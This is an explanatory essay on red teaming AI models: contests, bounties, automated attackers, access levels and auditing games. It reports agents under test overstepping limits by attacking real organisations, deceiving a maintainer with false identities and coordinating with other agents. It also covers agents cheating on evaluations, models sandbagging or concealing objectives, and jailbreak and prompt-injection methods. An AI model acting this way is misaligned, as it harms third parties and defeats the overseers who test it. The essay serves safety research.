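An AI agent that can break into a network on its own may also be able to get out of its test environment. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a later incident at AISI, which noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July during a test in which agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge.

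AISI found that agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It traced 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent used false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public open-source project to accept malicious code. Another left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used what it had left. AISI thought the actions had caused no real harm.

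The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block malicious use. The challenge was also nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards stranger methods. AISI could not establish when the agents treated the outside world as real, or how far they treated it as part of a fictional exercise.

Even so, 10 runs in 122 is a high rate for a test that someone may repeat many times. If every run carried the same independent risk, a tester who ran it ten times would have a 57% chance of at least one incident. The true figure is uncertain because some agents used material that others had left, so the runs were not fully independent.

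Nobody had told the agents to avoid the open internet or not to deceive people. Human red teamers would hardly need to be told, because they know that a client can authorize attacks only on its own systems and that they could go to prison for attacking anyone else's. Written rules of engagement therefore leave out much of what keeps a human test within bounds. When the tester is an AI agent, the owner has to write these limits down and also enforce them, because the agent may misread an instruction or fail to follow it.

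Testing the login service with an AI agent, for example, would require more safeguards than a human team's dummy accounts and emergency phone number. The owner would put a copy of the service on a network with no connection to the real accounts or the internet. A monitor would block forbidden actions as they happened, since an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone answered the phone. The owner could also end a run after a set time without progress, so that an agent with an impossible task did not keep looking for other ways to complete it.

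AISI drew similar lessons. It now wants testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, to monitor tests while they run, and to assume, when designing a test, that a capable model may go beyond its task. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also warned against relying on detection after an incident.

These limits matter for the results as well as for safety. A week before the incident, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. An agent that reaches the goal by a forbidden route has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. This can't be detected from the score alone, so someone has to examine what the agent did. Newer models have not necessarily been easier to keep within the rules. In September, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often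 than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI disabled internet access for Zero Energy. It also monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The error in the range's router still gave them more access than AISI had intended. The extra access was to other parts of the simulation, but a similar error at the outer boundary could have let them reach a real network.

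## What does red teaming of AI models take from software security, and what does not carry over?

Red teams also test AI models. Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's older red-team work in 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases with very different flaws.

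One product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg. A malicious video file could make the service send requests to internal computers that outsiders could not reach. This was an ordinary software vulnerability, and the developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and cutting it off from the network. In the other case, a model that accepted text and images usually refused to help with something illegal when a tester typed the request, but often complied when the tester wrote it on a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues attributed this to insufficient safety training; no line of code contained the mistake.

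Software testers' methods apply directly to flaws like the one in FFmpeg. AI red teams have also used them on flaws like the picture jailbreak, with more mixed results.

### The founding studies

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to attack another, in a setup that resembled a fuzzer. One model wrote questions, and the target, a DeepMind chatbot, answered them. A smaller model, trained as a classifier, then marked each answer as offensive or not.

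Perez and colleagues first prompted the attacking model with only the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 usable questions, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. They then trained the attacker by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. One version drew them more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", usually to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacker was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, much as a fuzzer can report thousands of crashes from one bug.

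Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 paid crowdworkers. The workers tried to make a model say harmful things. After each message, they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the second reply gave the worker another chance to succeed. An attack that works one time in ten has a 19% chance of working at least once in two replies.

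Anthropic used the attackers' choices to train a model that scored replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to build safer chatbots. Chatbots trained to earn high scores became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The type that was hardest to attack at any size wrote 16 replies and showed only the two with the best scores, but it often avoided harm by being evasive.

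Anderson complained in 1972 that a tiger team's results depended on who was on it. Hiring hundreds of workers to red team AI models did not remove this problem, because about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks.

The third early exercise was a public contest at DEF CON in August 2023. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report. Over two and a half days, participants attacked eight models in a jeopardy-style capture-the-flag competition. According to ITPro Today, the models were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into making false statements.

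The most successful methods resembled ordinary use. Participants asked for a story, gave the model a role to play or spoke as if they were experts, so ordinary users could cause the same failures by accident. The contest couldn't show which developer had the best safeguards, because the organisers did not label the data by developer, and some companies supplied a bare research model while others added separate safety programs.

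### Threat models and outside testers

A software red team states who the attacker is and what access they have. Bullwinkel and colleagues record much the same details when testing an AI product, along with the weakness and its possible impact, and recommend choosing the impact first and working backwards to the attack. They also consider users who mean no harm, and think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches one of them than when someone has worked to obtain it. In one operation, testers played people in distress, such as someone who had recently lost a relative, to see whether a chatbot's replies might make things worse.

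Other AI threat models stay close to those of software security. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, to make it act against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker's marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attacker controls only that email but can see the whole conversation up to that point and knows exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would seldom know so much, so the success rates they report are an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

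Developers have also adopted the practice of hiring outside testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of people at leading AI laboratories in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of outside testing. Outside testers can recommend blocking a product, which the developer's own team may be reluctant to do, but they usually have no power to block it themselves.

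Outside testers mostly access a model through the same interface as customers. Developers sometimes give experts a version without safeguards so they can test what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Testing that version does not show how hard the safeguards are to get past.

### Contests and bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Most public tests of AI models have combined a bounty with a contest.

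| Contest | Models | Participants | What they produced | What judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 8 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions | 2,702 submissions |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 1 | 495 | 200 reports | Reports worth $7,400 |
| Attacks on agents, 2025 | 22 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 successes |
| Hidden prompt injections, published 2026 | 13 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes |

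The rows measure different things, so they do not show whether models became safer or weaker. Even the totals for one event can be inconsistent. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, give an acceptance rate of 45.39% for 2023, but the counts in the same slides work out to 42%.

In 2023, a participant could score with one example of a model behaving badly. For 2024, the organisers wanted proper evaluations, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show in their reports that OLMo did not perform as its model card described. A model card is a document that describes what a model should do and how well it does it.

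*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it was for people used to software bugs to report flaws in the language model OLMo. One crash proves that a program has a bug, but everyone already knew that OLMo would sometimes fail, so one bad answer might be part of its expected failure rate. Judges most often rejected a report because it gave a single example of a known type of failure instead of showing a pattern.

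During the event, the judges introduced $50 payments for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer first submitted a series of single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. After several discussions he learned to show a systematic failure, and he earned $2,350 in all. The contest system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not report the failures and hide the many attempts in which the model had not failed.

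Anthropic built the same distinction into a challenge it ran with the bounty company HackerOne from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge tested new filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the challenge had eight levels, each with a forbidden question, and Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, one technique that consistently gets past the defences.

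The largest contest in the table took place in March and April 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest on its website, and the sponsors included the UK's AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios in which participants tried to make an agent with simulated tools break its instructions. In one, a shopping assistant had been told that its user was 14 years old, and participants had to get it to buy a gun.

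Participants broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions the attacker gave the agent directly. This may be the contest's most useful result for people who build agents, since agents often have to read web pages and messages from strangers.

Gray Swan's follow-up contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, also required that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack. Attacks still succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

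### Automated attackers

Automation spread quickly after the work of Perez and colleagues. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 42 used AI to help write test cases or find errors in another model's output. Microsoft's testers use their own free tool, PyRIT, which rewrites a request in many forms, continues an attack over several messages and scores the replies. According to Dziemian and colleagues, AI developers have also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained, to evaluate new models.

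Automated and human attackers tend to find different failures. In the comparison by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the questions written by paid human attackers were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those in the attacking model's first batch. The model was therefore better at finding innocent questions that drew offensive answers. People can more easily think of harms that nobody has listed yet. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues connected a jailbroken model to speech software to test whether the combination could run a telephone scam, which no existing benchmark measured.

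### Severity, disclosure and legal protection

Software security teams commonly rate a flaw from 0 to 10 under a published standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The rating depends partly on the access an attacker needs and the damage the attack can do, but it still involves judgement. In Anthropic's scan of open-source software, human reviewers downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical.

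AI failures are harder to rate because their severity depends so much on how people use the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records. An invented detail is harmless in fiction but could be dangerous in a medical summary. A developer who sells a general-purpose model doesn't know all the ways it will be used, so a severity rating for the model alone can only be provisional. The $50 and $500 payments at DEF CON were a crude severity scale based on how general a failure was rather than how much harm it could do.

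AI red teams cannot easily copy the software practice of giving maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, because an attack on one company's model often works on another's. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models.

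It is also harder to decide when it is safe to publish a flaw. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, which is an advantage over most software. But the update may only make an attack work less often, so the flaw may never be completely fixed. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

People who report software flaws also have some protection from prosecution. In 2022, for example, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. McGregor and colleagues note that the good relations behind such protection took decades to develop. It isn't clear how far policies like the Justice Department's cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist jokes, because that may not count as finding a security flaw.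 The tester could also lose their account for breaking the developer's terms of use.

McGregor and colleagues say that researchers lack protection and an established way to disclose AI flaws, and that this has stifled needed evaluations. A contest solves the legal problem for its participants, since the developer has agreed to the attack. But the developer can then choose which model they attack and which failures count.

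### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The referee in the Cyber Grand Challenge could check a controlled crash by reading two registers, but there is no equivalent test for harmful text. Ganguli and colleagues considered "harmful" too complex and subjective to define, so they left each crowdworker to decide what it meant.

The judges at DEF CON in 2024 sometimes could not tell from the text alone whether the model should have refused. The answer could depend on why the user wanted the information, or on the country, because some pictures of religious figures are illegal in one place and celebrated in another. Testers from one country may also not recognise a harmful stereotype from another. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an attempt to deal with this by recruiting more than 350 people in nine countries to look for biased stereotypes in English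 and regional languages.

Feffer and colleagues separate risks that depend on context, such as hate speech, from those that almost everyone would reject in any context, such as revealing private data. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 studied only the first kind and 19 only the second. Where people agree on what a failure is, a simple program can sometimes recognise it. For example, Perez and colleagues mention a few lines of code that look for a social security number.

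For most other failures, testers use a classifier or another language model as a judge, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies. Even a small error rate then matters. If the classifier in the study by Perez and colleagues had wrongly marked 1% of the harmless replies as offensive, it would have raised nearly 5,000 false alarms, about a quarter of the 18,444 replies it marked. People can find false alarms by reading the marked replies. Perez and colleagues considered missed failures worse, because nobody has a reason to check a reply that the classifier passed.

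Bullwinkel and colleagues find that models can judge simple matters well enough, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Fluent instructions for making something dangerous may not work, and only an expert can tell whether they do. The 2025 contest on attacking agents used AI judges for speed and let participants appeal to human experts.

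Part of the judging is easier when testing agents, because an agent takes actions as well as writing text. A program can check whether the assistant marked the deadline email as read, much as DARPA's referee checked a register. Dziemian and colleagues could rely on such checks alone in 7 of their 41 scenarios. In the other 34, a language model also had to judge the agent's final answer, for instance on how well it hid the attack. An answer passed if the model scored it above 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not test it on their own data.

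### One overflow and one jailbreak

The differences are easier to see if we follow two flaws from discovery to retest. The first is the overflow in the toy program from the discussion of fuzzing, which copies 96 bytes into a 64-byte space when a message begins with OPEN. The second is in a hypothetical company's chatbot that should refuse to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. A tester discovers that the chatbot sometimes writes one when the request is part of a short story.

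To confirm a buffer overflow, a tester resends the message that crashed the program, and the buffer overflows again. To confirm that a chatbot will write phishing emails, a tester might send the same request ten times and get three convincing emails, six refusals, and one email so clumsy that it would probably fool nobody. The tester would have to decide whether the clumsy email counts, and could report only that the attack works about three or four times in ten.

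A programmer can trace a crash to the line of code that copies too much data, but nobody can point to a similar line in a chatbot. A tester can change the story, wording or length of a prompt and see which changes matter, but this gives only a rough idea of the cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers have little insight into why a prompt works or which other prompts would do the same. Examining the model's activations may help, if the developer allows it.

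To repair the software flaw, the programmer enlarges the buffer to 96 bytes, and a colleague can read the change and see what it does. The chatbot's developer could add a filter that blocks phishing emails, or train the model further on examples of such stories followed by refusals. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, so its effects are hard to confine.

Safety training can change how a model responds to requests the training didn't cover, which is sometimes useful. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and the resulting refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But a chatbot may also start to refuse a novelist who wants a scene about fraud, or a bank that wants an example of a scam for a leaflet warning its customers. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures made a model refuse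 to say how to buy a can of Coke.

To retest the program, the tester sends it the original message, tries others that begin with OPEN, and runs the functional tests. The program always copies 96 bytes and now has room for 96, so no message can cause this overflow again.

With the chatbot, the tester sends the old request 20 times and gets 20 refusals. If the attack still worked 5% of the time, there would be a 36% chance of this result. The tester also has to try the request in film scripts, poems, other languages and pictures, then check that the novelist and the bank still get help. Later training could bring the flaw back, so *Reality Check* (2025) suggests repeating red-team exercises periodically to see whether updates have weakened safeguards.

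The contrast is not always this sharp. Software repairs can be superficial too, as tests of AI-written patches after the AI Cyber Challenge showed, and some failures of AI systems have simple causes. While judging reports on OLMo, McGregor and colleagues found a mistake in how the organisers had connected it to WildGuard, a separate model that detects harmful requests. When WildGuard detected one, the system only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still answer. Guaranteeing a refusal would have required an ordinary change to the code around the model.

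Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, and do not expect to remove every jailbreak. They hope prompt injections will end up like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which still exist but are now largely contained by layers of defence.

That comparison is probably too optimistic for harmful text. Defences against overflows rest on a rule about sizes that a machine can check, and nobody has a comparable rule for what a sentence means. The comparison is more plausible for agents, since ordinary software can stop an email assistant from deleting messages or sending money, regardless of the model's input.

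### What counts as red teaming

These exercises differ so much that some researchers doubt whether one name should cover them all. After the 2023 contest, CyberScoop called AI red teaming "essentially undefined". Feffer and colleagues supported this view with a detailed comparison of six exercises, including the three founding ones. Crowdworkers or conference visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task in some exercises, while testing in others lasted six or seven months before release. Some teams looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, and others looked for anything harmful. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong.

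None of the six led a developer to withhold a model. Developers have since become more cautious, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview. But the earlier record helps explain why Feffer and colleagues worried about how companies and governments used the term "red teaming".

Feffer and colleagues quote the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. The definition covered any structured effort to find flaws, including "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". Almost any test would qualify, so a company could say it had red-teamed a model without telling people much about the testing. Feffer and colleagues see some value in the practice, since every exercise they studied found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. But they say that offering it as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", meaning measures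 that reassure people without protecting them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that some scepticism is healthy and offer their experience partly as a reply to it. They distinguish red teaming, which can look for new harms in a particular product, from benchmarks. They also defend testing both the model and the software around it, because an attacker will use whatever is weakest, whether that is a model open to jailbreaks or an outdated video program. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompt injections to learn which internal functions a product had and to make it write a script that ran them. They then used the script to extract private data.

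This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness for a single operation. If a report names the system, the imagined user, the method, the weakness and the impact, a reader can tell what the team did, whatever the team calls it. It is less helpful for judging a company's work as a whole. Microsoft describes five cases from more than 80 operations, too few to show how many flaws its red team found or how many the product teams fixed. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, also finds that red teaming is increasingly hard to separate from audits and content moderation.

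The definition of red teaming now matters in law because, since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which in practice means the largest models. It calls for standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but does not specify how long the testing must last, how much access testers must have or how many failures are too many.

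## What does access to a model's internals add to testing it from outside?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes a little further than the AI Act. It calls for outside testers to have "appropriate" access to a model and, in most cases, at least 20 working days with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code does not explain what appropriate access means in practice, and that testers often get much less time. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

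### From a chat window to the weights

A tester may have anything from a chat window to a copy of the model. The table lists the main kinds of access, which a developer can combine.

| What the tester gets | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Sending requests and reading replies |
| Output probabilities | Measuring how close the model came to a different reply |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further, to see whether its refusals hide an ability |
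| Weights, activations and gradients | Calculating which inputs might work as attacks, and examining how the model processes them |
| Training data and documents | Learning what the model may have picked up and what the developer has already tested |

Even testers who can only chat with a model may have different levels of access. The developer may remove some or all of the safeguards, show testers the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, or let them prefill a reply, which means writing its first few words and letting the model continue.

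Access to a model's output probabilities helps testers find rare failures. Suppose the chatbot that should refuse to write phishing emails begins its reply by agreeing once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can only chat with it would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see this happen. A tester who can see the probability of each possible first word could read off the rate after one request. If a different wording raised the rate to three in 1,000, the second tester would notice at once, while the first would probably see only more refusals.

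Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A model that refuses a request may therefore still be able to carry it out. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, because customers can then fine-tune the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, so a report that gives only one of these labels leaves some doubt about what the testers could do.

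Training data and documents help a tester decide where to look. Casper and colleagues mention researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked. Outside testers can also use records of the developer's own tests to try something different. Karger and Schell found one of their Multics flaws this way, by looking for a place that Honeywell's audit had missed.

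### How gradients guide a search

A gradient measures how much a chosen result would change if each number in a calculation changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training to decide how to adjust the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the input, to find which changes to a request would make a forbidden reply more likely.

An attacker who can only chat with a model is roughly like the fuzzer that had to guess all four letters of OPEN at once in the toy program from the discussion of fuzzing. Refusals look much alike, so they give little sign of which request came closest. An attacker who can see output probabilities is more like the fuzzer that could check one letter at a time, because partial progress is visible. Gradients also indicate which change to try next.

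Using the gradient works best on images, because an attacker can make each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Text is harder, since there is nothing halfway between two words. The gradient only helps identify promising substitutions, and the attacker has to run the model to check them, but far fewer need checking. If a passage has 20 fragments and each could be replaced by any of 50,000 others, trying every one-fragment change would take a million queries. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of each change.

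In 2023 Zou and colleagues used a search of this kind against the safeguards of language models. It produced text that looks meaningless to a person, so human testers would be very unlikely to think of it. The researchers developed the attacks on models with public weights, but the attacks sometimes also worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

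Attacks do not transfer reliably between models, though. The 95 prompt injections that Dziemian and colleagues published worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Human participants wrote those attacks, and the researchers apparently chose them because they did not transfer, so they are evidence that transfer can fail but not of how often it does. If attacks borrowed from an open model fail, the tester has therefore learned fairly little about whether attacks calculated using the target's own internals would work.

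Searching for failures with queries alone can also work well. Perez and colleagues trained an attacking model that needed only the target's replies and a classifier to score them. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive against language models and some of the most effective attacks come from people. These methods tend to produce ordinary language, so they find different failures than a gradient search does. A tester with full access would want to use both.

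### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so a failure that depends on an unusual trigger is easy to miss. A single bad reply proves that a failure exists, but ruling failures out requires further assumptions, however many good replies the tester sees.

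They also think black-box testers learn too little from the failures they do find. These testers can't easily study the model separately from its filters or tell why a request caused a failure. The developer can train the model on those requests, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. A developer that knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might change its answers to suit the user's politics. A black-box tester can only look for signs of this by comparing answers. A tester with access to the model's activations could train a classifier to predict, from those numbers alone, whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would suggest the model lacks the information it needs to pander to either side, which would be stronger evidence against pandering than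 a set of even-handed answers. But the classifier might also fail because it was a poor one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to apply the most thorough kind of analysis to large models. Like black-box testing, white-box testing can't currently rule out failures in such models, but it gives testers more ways to look for them.

The usual objection to deeper access is that it puts the weights and the developer's trade secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues explain that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its design, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the weights. Someone who tests models for several companies could also carry ideas from one company to another.

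Both papers answer that the weights need not leave the developer's servers. (Casper is an author of both, so they are not independent.) Testers could submit analyses through a restricted interface that returns only the results, or work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be a smaller risk to trade secrets than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

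This addresses the concern about trade secrets reasonably well. It addresses theft of the weights less fully, because every extra person or interface adds some risk, even if the employees are trustworthy. Casper and colleagues concede that a tester could use some harmless-looking results to reconstruct the weights, and that how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem.

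Google defended black-box testing on its merits in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate view. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the system would behave in practice and the risks are lower. It leaves open when testers need more access.

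A developer might also argue that tests should match what a real attacker can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that real attackers tend to write clever prompts rather than compute gradients. If the weights are secret, testers who work on attacks that require them may have less time for attacks that any customer could try.

This is a good argument for starting with black-box tests, but a weaker one for using only them. An attacker's access can change, as it did when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked, and attacks developed on an open model may transfer to a closed one. Attackers also have far more time than a team with a week, which is one reason owners of ordinary software give testers the source code. A test that matches an outsider's access can estimate how hard the safeguards are to get past today, but it gives much less information about what the model could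 do if someone removed them.

### Source code and weights

Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing of a model to judging software without reading or changing its source code. The comparison is helpful, but it makes white-box testing of models sound easier than it is. Programmers can read source code directly, but people need interpretability tools to understand a model's weights and activations.

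Researchers often use three tools to examine a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier that tests the activations for one property, such as signs that the model is being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many separate features, which researchers label by looking at the text that triggers each one. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens shows which word the model would favour if the calculation stopped partway through them.

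*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applies the logit lens to a model that the researchers trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When the word was "smile", its probability rose sharply between about layers 30 and 37, although the model never wrote the word in its reply.

A tester with only the compiled version of a program has a similar problem, but can look up what every machine instruction means, which isn't possible for activations. A reading from one of these tools is more like a static analyser's warning. It suggests where to look, but the tester still has to find an input that confirms it. Gradients and fine-tuning largely avoid this difficulty, since a tester can use both without knowing what any particular weight does.

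### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In an influential 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. The team that failed reportedly had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

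The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but four teams are too few to show much. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without inside access. That team might also have been less skilled. If the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it is also unclear which helped. The training data apparently included documents about the behaviour, so a team could have learned a good deal by searching them without examining the weights. A convincing comparison would need several teams at each level of access and more than one model.

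In a second game, one team received more methods partway through. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied models that conceal their abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Their red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the input contained a secret signal, and the other three were harmless. A blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception.

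The blue team judged only one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and said that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like real mistakes. The probes would have led to somewhat better judgements, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Its distrust was partly justified, because the red team had trained two of the models to overuse double negatives, which triggered the probes.

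The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. But the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try this training on every model and test, and the training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too.

Later analysis showed that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test always restored its full performance. Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models did it. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that deliberately planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that develops unintentionally.

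The blue team in this game had the weights from the beginning. Taylor and colleagues attribute its failure in the first phase to relying too heavily on transcripts and prompts, which are black-box methods. The game is therefore better evidence about the methods the team chose than about the access it had, although Sheshadri and colleagues cite it as a case where black-box access was insufficient.

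### Black-box and white-box tools compared

People who have learned a model's secret cannot audit it again, so later studies mostly replaced the human teams with AI auditors, which can start fresh each time. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying knowing it. One kind, for instance, always answered as if the user were a woman, or always as if the user were a man. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret.

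When the auditor could prefill the model's replies, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of model. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped on those two, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. The white-box tools did better on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to produce its answer.

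AuditBench covers far more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One was prefilling, another made the model continue a plain text, and the third made it write the user's side of a conversation.

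White-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The agent did worst, succeeding in 22.3% of runs, with a tool that changed the model's activations in a way meant to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

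Access to a model's internals sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features connected with AI governance, asked the model about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

Much of the black-box tools' advantage came from a second model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than chat alone. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well Sheshadri and colleagues packaged each tool, though they had also refined the white-box tools through several rounds of filtering. A better agent might get more out of both kinds of tool.

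Despite the ranking, black-box testing alone can miss hidden behavior. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that displayed a hidden loyalty only in particular circumstances. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty in trials where the auditors did not know whom it served, even when they knew what triggered it. An automated auditor could not reliably distinguish these models from unmodified ones.

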